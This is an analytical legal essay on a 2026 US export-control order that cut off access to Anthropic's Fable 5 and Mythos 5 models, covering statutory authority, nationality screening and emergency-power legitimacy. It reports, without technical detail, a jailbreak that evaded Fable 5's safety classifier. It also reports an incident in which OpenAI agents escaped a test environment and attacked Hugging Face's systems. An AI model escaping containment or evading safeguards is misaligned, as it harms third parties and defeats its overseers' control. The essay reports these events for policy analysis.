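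One provision of the rule, however, comes close to licensing the service itself. Data centers that already serve the affected companies must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. BIS may be moving toward controlling remote services in general, but it has so far claimed that power over models only in private letters to Anthropic.

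### Could military intelligence justify a worldwide rule?

Under § 744.22(b), BIS can require a license for "specific" exports if there is an unacceptable risk of "use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work in the listed countries, or of the item reaching those countries' military intelligence services, "wherever located".

The government can reasonably argue that these words let BIS require licenses for exports to countries that are not listed. The regulation limits whose use can justify a license requirement, but it does not say that the exports themselves must be going to the listed countries. A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account in Paris under a false name, or pay someone in Brazil to pass on the answers, and a ban on users in Russia would not prevent either.

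But BIS has to connect the risk to the exports it restricts. The order covered every foreign customer, and it applied to a British engineer at Anthropic's headquarters just as it did to an unknown customer with a prepaid card. If it were enough that someone might pass an answer to Russia, BIS could use the regulation to control any online product in any country, and the regulation's list of countries would hardly limit its power. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis, but that alone does not explain why the order had to cover every country.

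The regulation's definitions are also narrower than its title suggests. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or repairing certain military items to support a military intelligence service. Asking Fable 5 to translate intercepted messages might not qualify. The government would do better to rely on who the user is, since the regulation also covers exports for organizations such as Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. But the regulation applies only to the intelligence arms of armed forces, and BIS covers other intelligence agencies in a separate section. Suspecting that a telecommunications company had links to China would not be enough without some connection to military intelligence.

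Members of Congress questioned this part of the order in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They wanted to know who had taken part in the technical evaluations, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

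The regulation does not require a product to be unique, so the government could act against Fable 5 even if a rival was equally dangerous. But if Russian officers could get the same help from a model that anyone can download, it is harder to see why their access to Fable 5 was an "unacceptable" risk.

### Could Commerce skip the usual steps?

Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

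The provision fits the form of Lutnick's action well. As printed in the U.S. Code, it permits controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does. But it applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president leads an interagency process that includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The participants must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

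The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed these steps, though they cited the wrong paragraph, § 4817(b)(2)(B). According to S&P Global, Kessler answered in July that Commerce did not need an interagency review to send an is-informed letter. He may be right about letters under the military intelligence regulation, which has no such requirement. But his answer does not explain how Commerce could use § 4817 for a technology that nobody had identified through the required process.

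The government could argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish a public consultation first, because an emergency might be over before the comment period closed. But the provision for interim controls makes sense even if consultation must come first. Once officials have identified a technology, they can control it by interim letter while BIS writes the detailed rules. The government might also point out that in November 2018 Commerce invited public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But Commerce was asking how to identify such technologies, and its notice did not identify Claude or any other model.

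The paragraph that the House members cited by mistake creates a different problem for Lutnick, because it requires the secretary to consider which countries are already under export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology when he sets the level of control. A rule that treats Canada and North Korea alike is hard to reconcile with that duty, unless the department considered the difference and had a reason to disregard it. Congress also said that Commerce does not have to require licenses for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers, but it did not forbid Commerce from requiring them.

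The military intelligence regulation is the stronger of Lutnick's two grounds, judging by the statutory text. It still depends on treating use of a hosted model as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's case.

### Would another law have worked better?

BIS could have used § 744.6 of its own regulations, which does not depend on an export. It restricts what Americans may do to help certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services. In 2021, BIS confirmed in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* that these limits apply even when the items are not subject to the EAR. The 2009 cloud opinion had already warned that a provider could break § 744.6 by knowingly supplying a service to a missile program. The section suits a hosted model much better than rules that depend on an export, but it would support a ban on serving military intelligence agencies,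 not on serving all foreigners.

Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could in future put models above some technical threshold into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that all developers would know which capabilities worried the government. This would make the rules clearer and fairer between companies, but it would not make remote use an export.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a poor fit for a shutdown. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts. An administration could try to use it to reserve a company's computing power for the military. But the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before using the allocation power to control its general distribution in the civilian market. Scarcity would be hard to show for Fable 5, because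 officials objected that too many people could get it.

In 2019, Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsuitable as a basis for the shutdown order because it was aimed at technology coming into the country. It also requires officials to determine which countries or people are adversaries, so it would not support a rule against all foreigners.

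The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, covers services more directly than the EAR does. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department has used IEEPA to bar Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter, and IEEPA contains an important exception.

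The exception is the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal district courts relied on it when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Legion LegalTech argues that it protects Claude's answers too. The government could reply that the Treasury applies the exception only to materials that already exist, and Claude writes each answer after the user asks. The amendment also does not cover some exports that the government controls for national security reasons.

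The Harvard Law Review describes this exception as a limit that the EAR lacks. That is true of the EAR in general, but § 4817 bars the secretary from using the section's emerging technology controls on anything described in IEEPA's list of exceptions. The Berman Amendment therefore also limits one of the two grounds Lutnick cited. The military intelligence regulation has no such restriction.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the emergency powers in IEEPA do not let the president impose tariffs. The administration had argued that tariffs are a way to "regulate" imports, which the statute allows. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that reading, noting that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission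 from Congress to use a power of great economic and political importance. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case.

The ruling is an imperfect precedent for the June 12 order. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, while banning transactions is a normal use of both IEEPA and export control law. ECRA is also a permanent and detailed statute about exports, so the government could argue more convincingly that Congress meant to give it this kind of power. But Lutnick, like the administration in the tariff case, relied on a new meaning for familiar words. A court that took the same approach would look at how officials understood "export" and "release" before June 12, and BIS's own cloud opinions would be strong evidence against him.

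## Why could the order not be obeyed selectively?

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign access, so its terms allowed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals and keep serving everyone else. According to Mayer Brown, the company said it was not technically feasible to block only foreign persons on short notice. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and calls compliance "completely impossible" under the deemed export rule, because location checks cannot exclude a foreign engineer who works in San Francisco. The article overstates its case when it argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, since every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, which gives the provider a better checkpoint than most exporters have. But Anthropic did not know enough about the people sending the requests to block only foreign nationals.

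### Where users were and who they were

As the Harvard Law Review pointed out, Lutnick restricted exports by territory and by citizenship. If using a model counts as exporting it, a user had to be in the United States and also be a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. That would exclude an American on holiday in Paris and a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago.

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that location is the easier of the two to check. A provider can estimate it from a user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. People can get around such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Even a perfect location check would have let in foreign nationals who were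 inside the United States, such as the Canadian in Chicago.

Anthropic had little information about its users' nationality. According to the R Street Institute, people opened accounts with an email address and a registration form that did not ask for their nationality. The company had begun checking some users' identities through a contractor, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the check requires a photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license. But foreign residents can get American driver's licenses too, and many Americans have no passport.

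Anthropic also could not have decided whom to block by passport alone, because the deemed export rule exempts green card holders, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm. It could lawfully serve a French citizen with a green card but not one with a student visa, though both might show the same kind of passport. It would have needed immigration documents as well as identity documents.

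Anthropic published its new privacy policy on June 8, four days before Lutnick's letter, according to the copy on ConductAtlas. The change was therefore unlikely to be a response to the order, although HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests that it was, and that its purpose was to let Anthropic collect data on citizenship. The policy's section on verification concerns age and identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the new checks also did not apply to business subscriptions.

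### Users whom Anthropic never met

Business subscriptions were a large part of the reason the order could not be obeyed selectively. A bank that subscribes to Claude may give access to thousands of employees and contractors in several countries. A software company may build Claude into its own product, so that its customers use the model without an Anthropic account. Anthropic's privacy policy in force on June 12 left these businesses to handle their users' personal data themselves.

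Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control indirect use too. An American programmer could start an automated agent that calls Fable 5 and sends the results to a colleague in India. Other internal tools send prompts to a model automatically. Anthropic would see a request from a known American company, but not who would read the answer. It also sold access through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had their own customers.

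Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is an American company, but some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Those developers would have lost access even with perfect screening, but Legion's American staff lost it only because Anthropic could not screen.

Anthropic knew who its own employees were, but the order also covered its foreign engineers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share affected by the order must have been smaller.

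Sorting staff by citizenship also carries legal risk for employers. The Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs, according to Wilson Sonsini. SpaceX had said that under export law it could hire only citizens and permanent residents, but that law treats refugees and people with asylum like citizens. The department later dropped the case. A company that excluded all its foreign-born engineers overnight could have made the same mistake.

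### What a small error rate would have meant

Suppose a provider has 100 million users and must refuse the 60 million who are foreign nationals. It builds a nationality check that is right 99% of the time.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million foreign nationals | 600,000 by mistake | 59.4 million |
| 40 million permitted users | 39.6 million | 400,000 by mistake |

This is far better than a shutdown for the permitted users, because 400,000 of them lose access instead of 40 million, but it could be much worse for the provider. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", Reuters reported in the Miami Herald. Under ECRA, the maximum civil fine has been $374,474 per violation since January 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025). That amount applies until the department next adjusts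 it, under eCFR's *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. BIS can instead fine a company twice the value of the transaction, if that is more.

If BIS counted each of the 600,000 people as one violation, the maximum fine would be about $225 billion. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan. A check that was right 99.99% of the time would still admit 6,000 foreign nationals, and the maximum fine would be more than $2 billion. The fines would be higher if BIS counted every answer as a separate export, and nobody knew how it would count.

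BIS would almost certainly not have sought such sums, and its penalty guidelines give companies credit for serious efforts to comply. But under ECRA, people who willfully break the rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can bar a company from exporting. Executives who reopened a model knowing that their check let in hundreds of thousands of foreigners would have had trouble calling the violations accidental. ECRA set no penalty for refusing service to Americans, so the company's safest choice was to refuse everyone.

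Legion's complaint says that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access "under threat of enforcement consequences", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government could say that Anthropic chose the shutdown, but Legion has the stronger argument. Anthropic had to choose between a shutdown and an unreliable check because the government made the order effective at once and did not say what kind of check would be good enough.

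### How encryption sellers kept serving Americans

Encryption companies in the 1990s also had to keep a product from foreigners, but few stopped selling it at home. Many made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export. They could easily sell the strong version in shops, but putting it on the internet was harder because anyone in the world could download it.

Under the Commerce Department's encryption rules of December 1996, posting strong encryption software online counted as an export unless the website operator took adequate precautions. The operator could do this by checking the address of each computer that requested the file, to verify that it was in the United States. The site also had to warn users that they needed a license to export the software, and users had to confirm that they understood. Operators could use other precautions if the department approved them in writing.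 The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which distributed PGP, had already been asking people about their eligibility before letting them download it.

These methods satisfied the rules because the rules depended mostly on where the software went. Selling an encryption program inside the United States was generally not an export, even if the buyer was a foreign student. Operators also knew which precautions were enough. An operator who took them had done what the department required, even if somebody in Germany got the program by disguising their location and making a false declaration. Each customer downloaded a program once, so the seller did not have to keep checking who was using it.

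Anthropic had something like an export version, because its older models remained available everywhere. Under a rule based on location, it could have offered Fable 5 in the United States and Claude Opus 4.8 abroad, probably within hours. Under a rule like the 1996 one, it could then have asked users to declare that they were eligible.

A determined spy could easily have evaded such a system. The government could accept this in the 1990s because it was mainly concerned with ordinary users. In June 2026 Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and an intelligence service can easily buy a VPN and tick a box. The 1996 precautions would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans but done little about the danger named in the letter.

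### The narrower measures

Officials and Anthropic had several options between leaving Fable 5 alone and switching it off. These options differ in what they require and how quickly a provider can apply them.

| Measure | What it needs | How quickly it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the safeguard | Details of the jailbreak, a retrained classifier and testers | About two weeks in June 2026 |
| Blocking one class of request | A classifier that recognizes the class | Probably hours or days if it already exists |
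| Limiting access to vetted organizations | A list that both sides accept | At once if the list exists |
| Blocking named countries | Location checks | Already in place for adversaries |
| Identity checks | Documents, rules on immigration status and help from business customers | Minutes per person, but probably months for everyone |
| Exempting the provider's staff | A sentence in the order | At once |

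Patching was the most direct answer to Amazon's finding. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes handling jailbreaks the way security researchers handle software flaws. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair its safeguards. Regulators would go further only if the repair failed. But the flawed model would stay available while engineers worked. This is tolerable when a flaw is hard to find and few people know about it. Amazon's researchers had used fairly ordinary requests, so other people might have found the same method.

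Blocking a class of request could have covered that gap. Anthropic could have made Fable 5's classifiers divert many more requests to Opus 4.8. To stop Amazon's technique, the classifiers would have had to catch requests to read code and fix its flaws, but such requests are a normal part of programming. Programmers would have lost much of what they wanted from Fable 5, while translators and novelists could have kept using it. Officials would also have had to trust the same kind of classifier that Amazon had just evaded. Still, this measure depends on what people ask for, so it fits a jailbreak better than a nationality rule does.

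For Mythos 5, a list of vetted organizations was the obvious choice. Herrera and Nolan reported that Project Glasswing began with 12 American technology and financial firms, and that Anthropic added about 40 more American companies in consultation with US security agencies. Officials had since lost some trust in Anthropic's choices, but they could have let these companies keep access on June 12 while they reviewed the rest.

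Blocking countries would have added little, since Anthropic was already blocking America's adversaries. It also would not have addressed Semafor's report that China may have gained access through an organization. Officials could have dealt with that by naming the organization. According to Just Security, earlier is-informed letters usually concerned specific counterparties. An exporter can check its customers against a list of names, as Anthropic had reportedly shown with the telecommunications company.

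Extending identity checks to everyone would have been slow, but Anthropic could have introduced them gradually, giving Fable 5 to people who proved they were eligible while the rest used older models. Large business customers could have helped, because defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have long tracked which employees may see controlled technology. Their written technology control plans set out who gets access, how the employer screens them and how it protects the information.

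The same plans could have covered Anthropic's foreign engineers. Just Security recommends light checks for most staff and much stricter ones for the few who can copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Licensing the engineers instead would have been slow, because each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. An exemption in the letter would have avoided the delay. Officials may have left it out on purpose, since some had reportedly proposed, before the June executive order, barring foreign employees from the most advanced models.

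### Were they available in time?

Maldonado argues that the settlement proves narrower options existed, because about 100 vetted institutions regained access to Mythos 5. The June 26 letter does show that officials found restricted access acceptable. But the exemption also covered foreign employees, so the government never tested whether anyone could screen users by nationality. It made the partial release workable by dropping the screening requirement for approved organizations.

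The letter also kept a restriction that prevented no obvious danger. According to the text quoted by Axios, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 but left those on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, those employees could work with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version with more.

When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier and no nationality check for ordinary users. This is good evidence that a targeted fix was feasible, but not that Anthropic could have made one on the first night. The company spent about two weeks developing the classifier with the government, including some time on testing and negotiation.

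The government's best reply to Maldonado is that if officials believed attackers could use the jailbreak immediately, they could not wait two weeks for a patch. Maldonado herself would keep a global shutdown available where there is a credible risk of catastrophe. Officials also maintained that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by pausing the model voluntarily.

The reply is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. A short pause might have been reasonable while officials examined Amazon's report and Anthropic widened its filters. But neither exempting Anthropic's staff nor letting trusted American organizations keep Mythos 5 required two weeks of engineering. Amazon's finding also concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 largely lacked by design. Even if the danger justified shutting down Fable 5 immediately, it does not explain why those exemptions took until June 26.

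Selective compliance might not have satisfied the officials. If Anthropic had been able to identify every foreign national that Friday, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans without fixing the jailbreak, and an American criminal could have used it. An American could also have passed the model's answers to someone abroad, as the R Street Institute observed. If the officials were worried about foreign access, a nationality rule makes sense, but cutting off Americans was an unwanted side effect. If they were worried about the jailbreak, they needed Anthropic to be unable to comply selectively, because only a full shutdown would have kept the flawed model from everyone.

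## When is emergency executive action legitimate?

A statute can authorize an order without making it legitimate. Legal scholars disagree about whether ordinary law can bind officials in an emergency, and about how people outside the government could tell a real danger from a pretext. Most American discussions of the subject begin with a case about steel mills.

### Congress, the president and declared emergencies

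In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers mostly remember the case for Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when acting with permission from Congress, express or implied. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where whether the action is lawful may depend on events. When a president defies Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president can rely only on what the Constitution gives the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had considered allowing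 such seizures in 1947 and had chosen other procedures.

The government would put the June 12 order in Jackson's first category, because Congress gave the Commerce Department wide discretion in ECRA. That argument works only if using a hosted model counts as an export. If it does not, the order probably falls in the second category, the "zone of twilight," because the House has voted to give the department power over remote access but the bill has not become law. A challenger could also argue for the third category, on the ground that Lutnick skipped the consultation process that ECRA sets out for emerging technologies.

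Congress later tried to regulate emergencies directly. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who wants to use emergency powers granted by Congress must declare an emergency, name the statutes involved and publish the declaration. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner. These limits are weaker than they appear. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Since the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency. In 2019 it voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

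The act did not apply to the June 12 order, because ECRA is permanent law and does not depend on an emergency. The previous export statute lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept export controls in force by declaring an emergency and relying on IEEPA. The Commerce Department's encryption rules, which Bernstein and Junger challenged, rested on such a declaration. Since 2018, BIS has been able to impose a license requirement by letter without a declared emergency, and it does not have to publish the letter or renew it each year. Requiring a declaration probably would not have stopped Lutnick, but Trump would have had to name the threat and the statute in public.

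### Can law bind officials in an emergency?

The law professor Adrian Vermeule thinks that legal limits on emergency action are mostly illusory. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) takes its name from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who thought that no legal rule could govern a true emergency. In it, Vermeule describes two kinds of gap in the law. A black hole is an area where a statute or court ruling exempts officials from legal limits altogether. In a grey hole, limits exist but are so flexible that officials can do more or less as they please. For example, a court may ask whether an agency acted "reasonably" and then accept almost any reason when national security is at stake. Vermeule considers these gaps unavoidable because legislators cannot foresee the next crisis and judges will not risk obstructing the response to it.

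Export control law fits his description well. Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them. This exemption is close to a black hole, though people can still bring constitutional claims. The "unacceptable risk" test in Lutnick's regulation could easily become a grey hole.

Vermeule took both terms from David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher who drew the opposite conclusion in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). Dyzenhaus regards grey holes as worse than black ones because they make lawless action look lawful. He argues that officials, legislators and judges can all keep emergency action within the law if they design institutions for it. One of his examples is a British commission that hears appeals in immigration cases involving national security. Its members can examine secret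 evidence, and lawyers with security clearance challenge that evidence on the appellant's behalf. The arrangement has serious faults, since those lawyers generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the appellant. But it shows that independent review is possible even when evidence must stay secret. A similar body could have read the NSA's reported assessment of Fable 5.

Elena Chachko's *Administrative National Security* (2020) focuses on routine security measures rather than dramatic emergencies. Over the previous two decades, she writes, American agencies had come to apply measures such as sanctions and no-fly lists directly to particular people and companies for indefinite periods. She sees this as a form of administrative adjudication, in which an agency decides individual cases. An is-informed letter fits her account because it names one company and has no end date.

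Chachko's account makes the June 12 order look less like an exception to normal government. It also suggests judging the order by whether it followed agencies' routines for individual cases, such as keeping a file and consulting other departments. These routines can restrain the officials in charge. Lutnick used an agency's ordinary power without a formal interagency review.

### The case for acting fast and in secret

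The best argument for an order like Lutnick's starts from the fact that shutting down a safe model by mistake is easier to reverse than leaving a dangerous one running. Customers get the safe model back after a few weeks, but somebody may use the dangerous one to break into a hospital's computers, and nobody can undo that harm. Anyone who learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can use it from anywhere until the provider blocks it, so a month of public comment would mainly tell more people about the flaw.

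Officials can defend secrecy in much the same way. They might have had to reveal how the jailbreak worked, or what the NSA knew about foreign hackers, to prove in public that Fable 5 was dangerous. Congress also could not easily have written a precise standard in advance, because nobody knew what the next model could do.

A developer should also not be the only judge of its own product. Anthropic knew Fable 5 better than any official, but it was earning money from the model while it assessed how serious the fault was. It also knew less than the NSA about who might exploit the fault. Even a developer with good intentions can miss what its systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced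 it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Cases of economic and social harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop it or an institution to use that authority. Two language models classified the incidents, and the fact that nobody stopped a system does not prove that stopping it would have been wise. Still, the finding counts against leaving the decision to stop a system to its developers.

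Anthropic accepts the principle that the government may stop dangerous models. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favoritism.

These arguments justify a quick first decision much better than an order with no end date. Being able to reverse a mistaken shutdown helps only if somebody does reverse it. The need for secrecy was also limited, at least toward Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report.

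### The case against this order

Rozenshtein called the June 12 order a "standardless export letter". The government had published no level of hacking ability or jailbreak severity at which it would act. Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Trump's executive order of early June called for a benchmark to identify "covered frontier models" by August 1. The White House later said it had finished this framework on time but did not disclose its contents or who had reviewed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), so developers who wanted to comply still could not read the standard.

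A clause in the executive order had also given developers reason to expect a voluntary system with no license requirement. Under the clause, the section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Lutnick did not violate it, because it did not forbid officials to use other laws.

Another objection is that Lutnick acted against only one company. The government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar hacking abilities, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. A regulator can reasonably start with the model that worries it most, but the choice of remedy is harder to defend. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, asked why a flaw too dangerous for citizens of allied countries would be acceptable for Americans.

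The settlement raises a similar problem. No statute required the promises that Anthropic made in private talks to get the controls lifted. A company whose main product is offline is in a poor position to refuse, and its competitors cannot tell what they would have to promise in the same situation.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Brown thinks it is naive to expect these to be neutral, because any power to block models will invite favoritism. She may be right that no statute would prevent favoritism, but published criteria would at least let outsiders compare how officials treated similar models, which they could not do in June.

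### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Suspicion of Lutnick's motives comes largely from a dispute earlier in the year. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Judge Rita Lin recounts these events in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

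The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. He then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Until then the government had used this label only for entities tied to foreign adversaries, according to Faegre Drinker. Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

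Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The memo's main claim was that Anthropic could access models the military was already using, and the government had since backed away from that claim. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin did not believe that officials who feared sabotage would have kept negotiating with Anthropic or later discussed working with it on Mythos.

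Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the ruling, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to this argument and upheld the other designation two to one on September 25 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. He also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

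Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with subversion and deceit, not with a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that, on Katsas's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

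Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in her case. But the two judges disagree about motive, although they considered much the same events. One likely reason is that Lin was also ruling on the public posts and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which went far beyond choosing a supplier.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse predicted that the full court would grant it, noting that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

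### Was the June 12 order retaliation?

Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. A company must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Anthropic could probably show that its criticism of the Pentagon was protected and that the loss of its two best models would discourage others. Motive would be harder to prove for June 12, and the evidence is weaker than in Lin's case.

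| Type of evidence | Pentagon designation | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| What the responsible officials said | Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology as they announced the measures. | Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. |
| Timing | The measures came a day after Amodei's public refusal. | The order came a day after Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the jailbreak. |
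| Evidence of danger | Michael wrote his memo three days after the public announcements. | Officials had Amazon's findings and say they consulted the NSA. |
| Later dealings | Michael wrote that a contract was close. | Anthropic added a classifier, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. |

Hegseth is the main link between the two episodes. On June 13 he wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Hegseth was plainly pleased, but the order came from Lutnick's department. Brown noted that Anthropic did not accuse the administration of retaliation in its June 12 statement.

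Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and as a major investor in Anthropic it had little reason to invent a problem. This is evidence that the order was not retaliation. So is the reported NSA review, if the unnamed officials' account is accurate. The Washington Post's report that the NSA wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out is harder to interpret. It suggests that security officials had their own concerns, but also that some of them had decided on emergency controls before Amazon found the jailbreak.

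The quick settlement is also ambiguous evidence of the officials' motives. An administration determined to ruin Anthropic probably would not have released its models within three weeks. But Lin thought officials' willingness to make a quiet deal after a public punishment was a sign of retaliation. The June settlement is better evidence of good faith than Michael's email, because it included a fix for the fault officials had complained about.

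If Anthropic sued, the government would probably borrow Katsas's reasoning and argue that it acted because the company would not withdraw a flawed model, not because of the company's opinions. On the public evidence, that explanation is more likely than retaliation, though ill feeling may have made officials less patient. Favoritism is harder to rule out, because Lutnick later praised Anthropic for being "back on the right side", which is an odd way to describe compliance with a rule about foreign military intelligence. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the officials had followed their normal practice.

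### The request to OpenAI

The closest available comparison is the government's request, two weeks later, that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The Guardian reported the general release on July 9, after a delay of about two weeks. The request suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, not just about Anthropic. But they made it after critics had accused them of singling Anthropic out, so it is only modest evidence of what they thought on June 12.

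Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the next year. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI were also giving the government early access to their models.

A request has advantages over an order. Nobody lost a tool they had already built into their business, and officials did not have to stretch the meaning of "export". A staggered release also lets the first users find flaws while few people can exploit them. Anthropic had chosen a similar approach for Mythos. If a request can achieve this, officials should rarely need an emergency order for a model that is not yet on the market.

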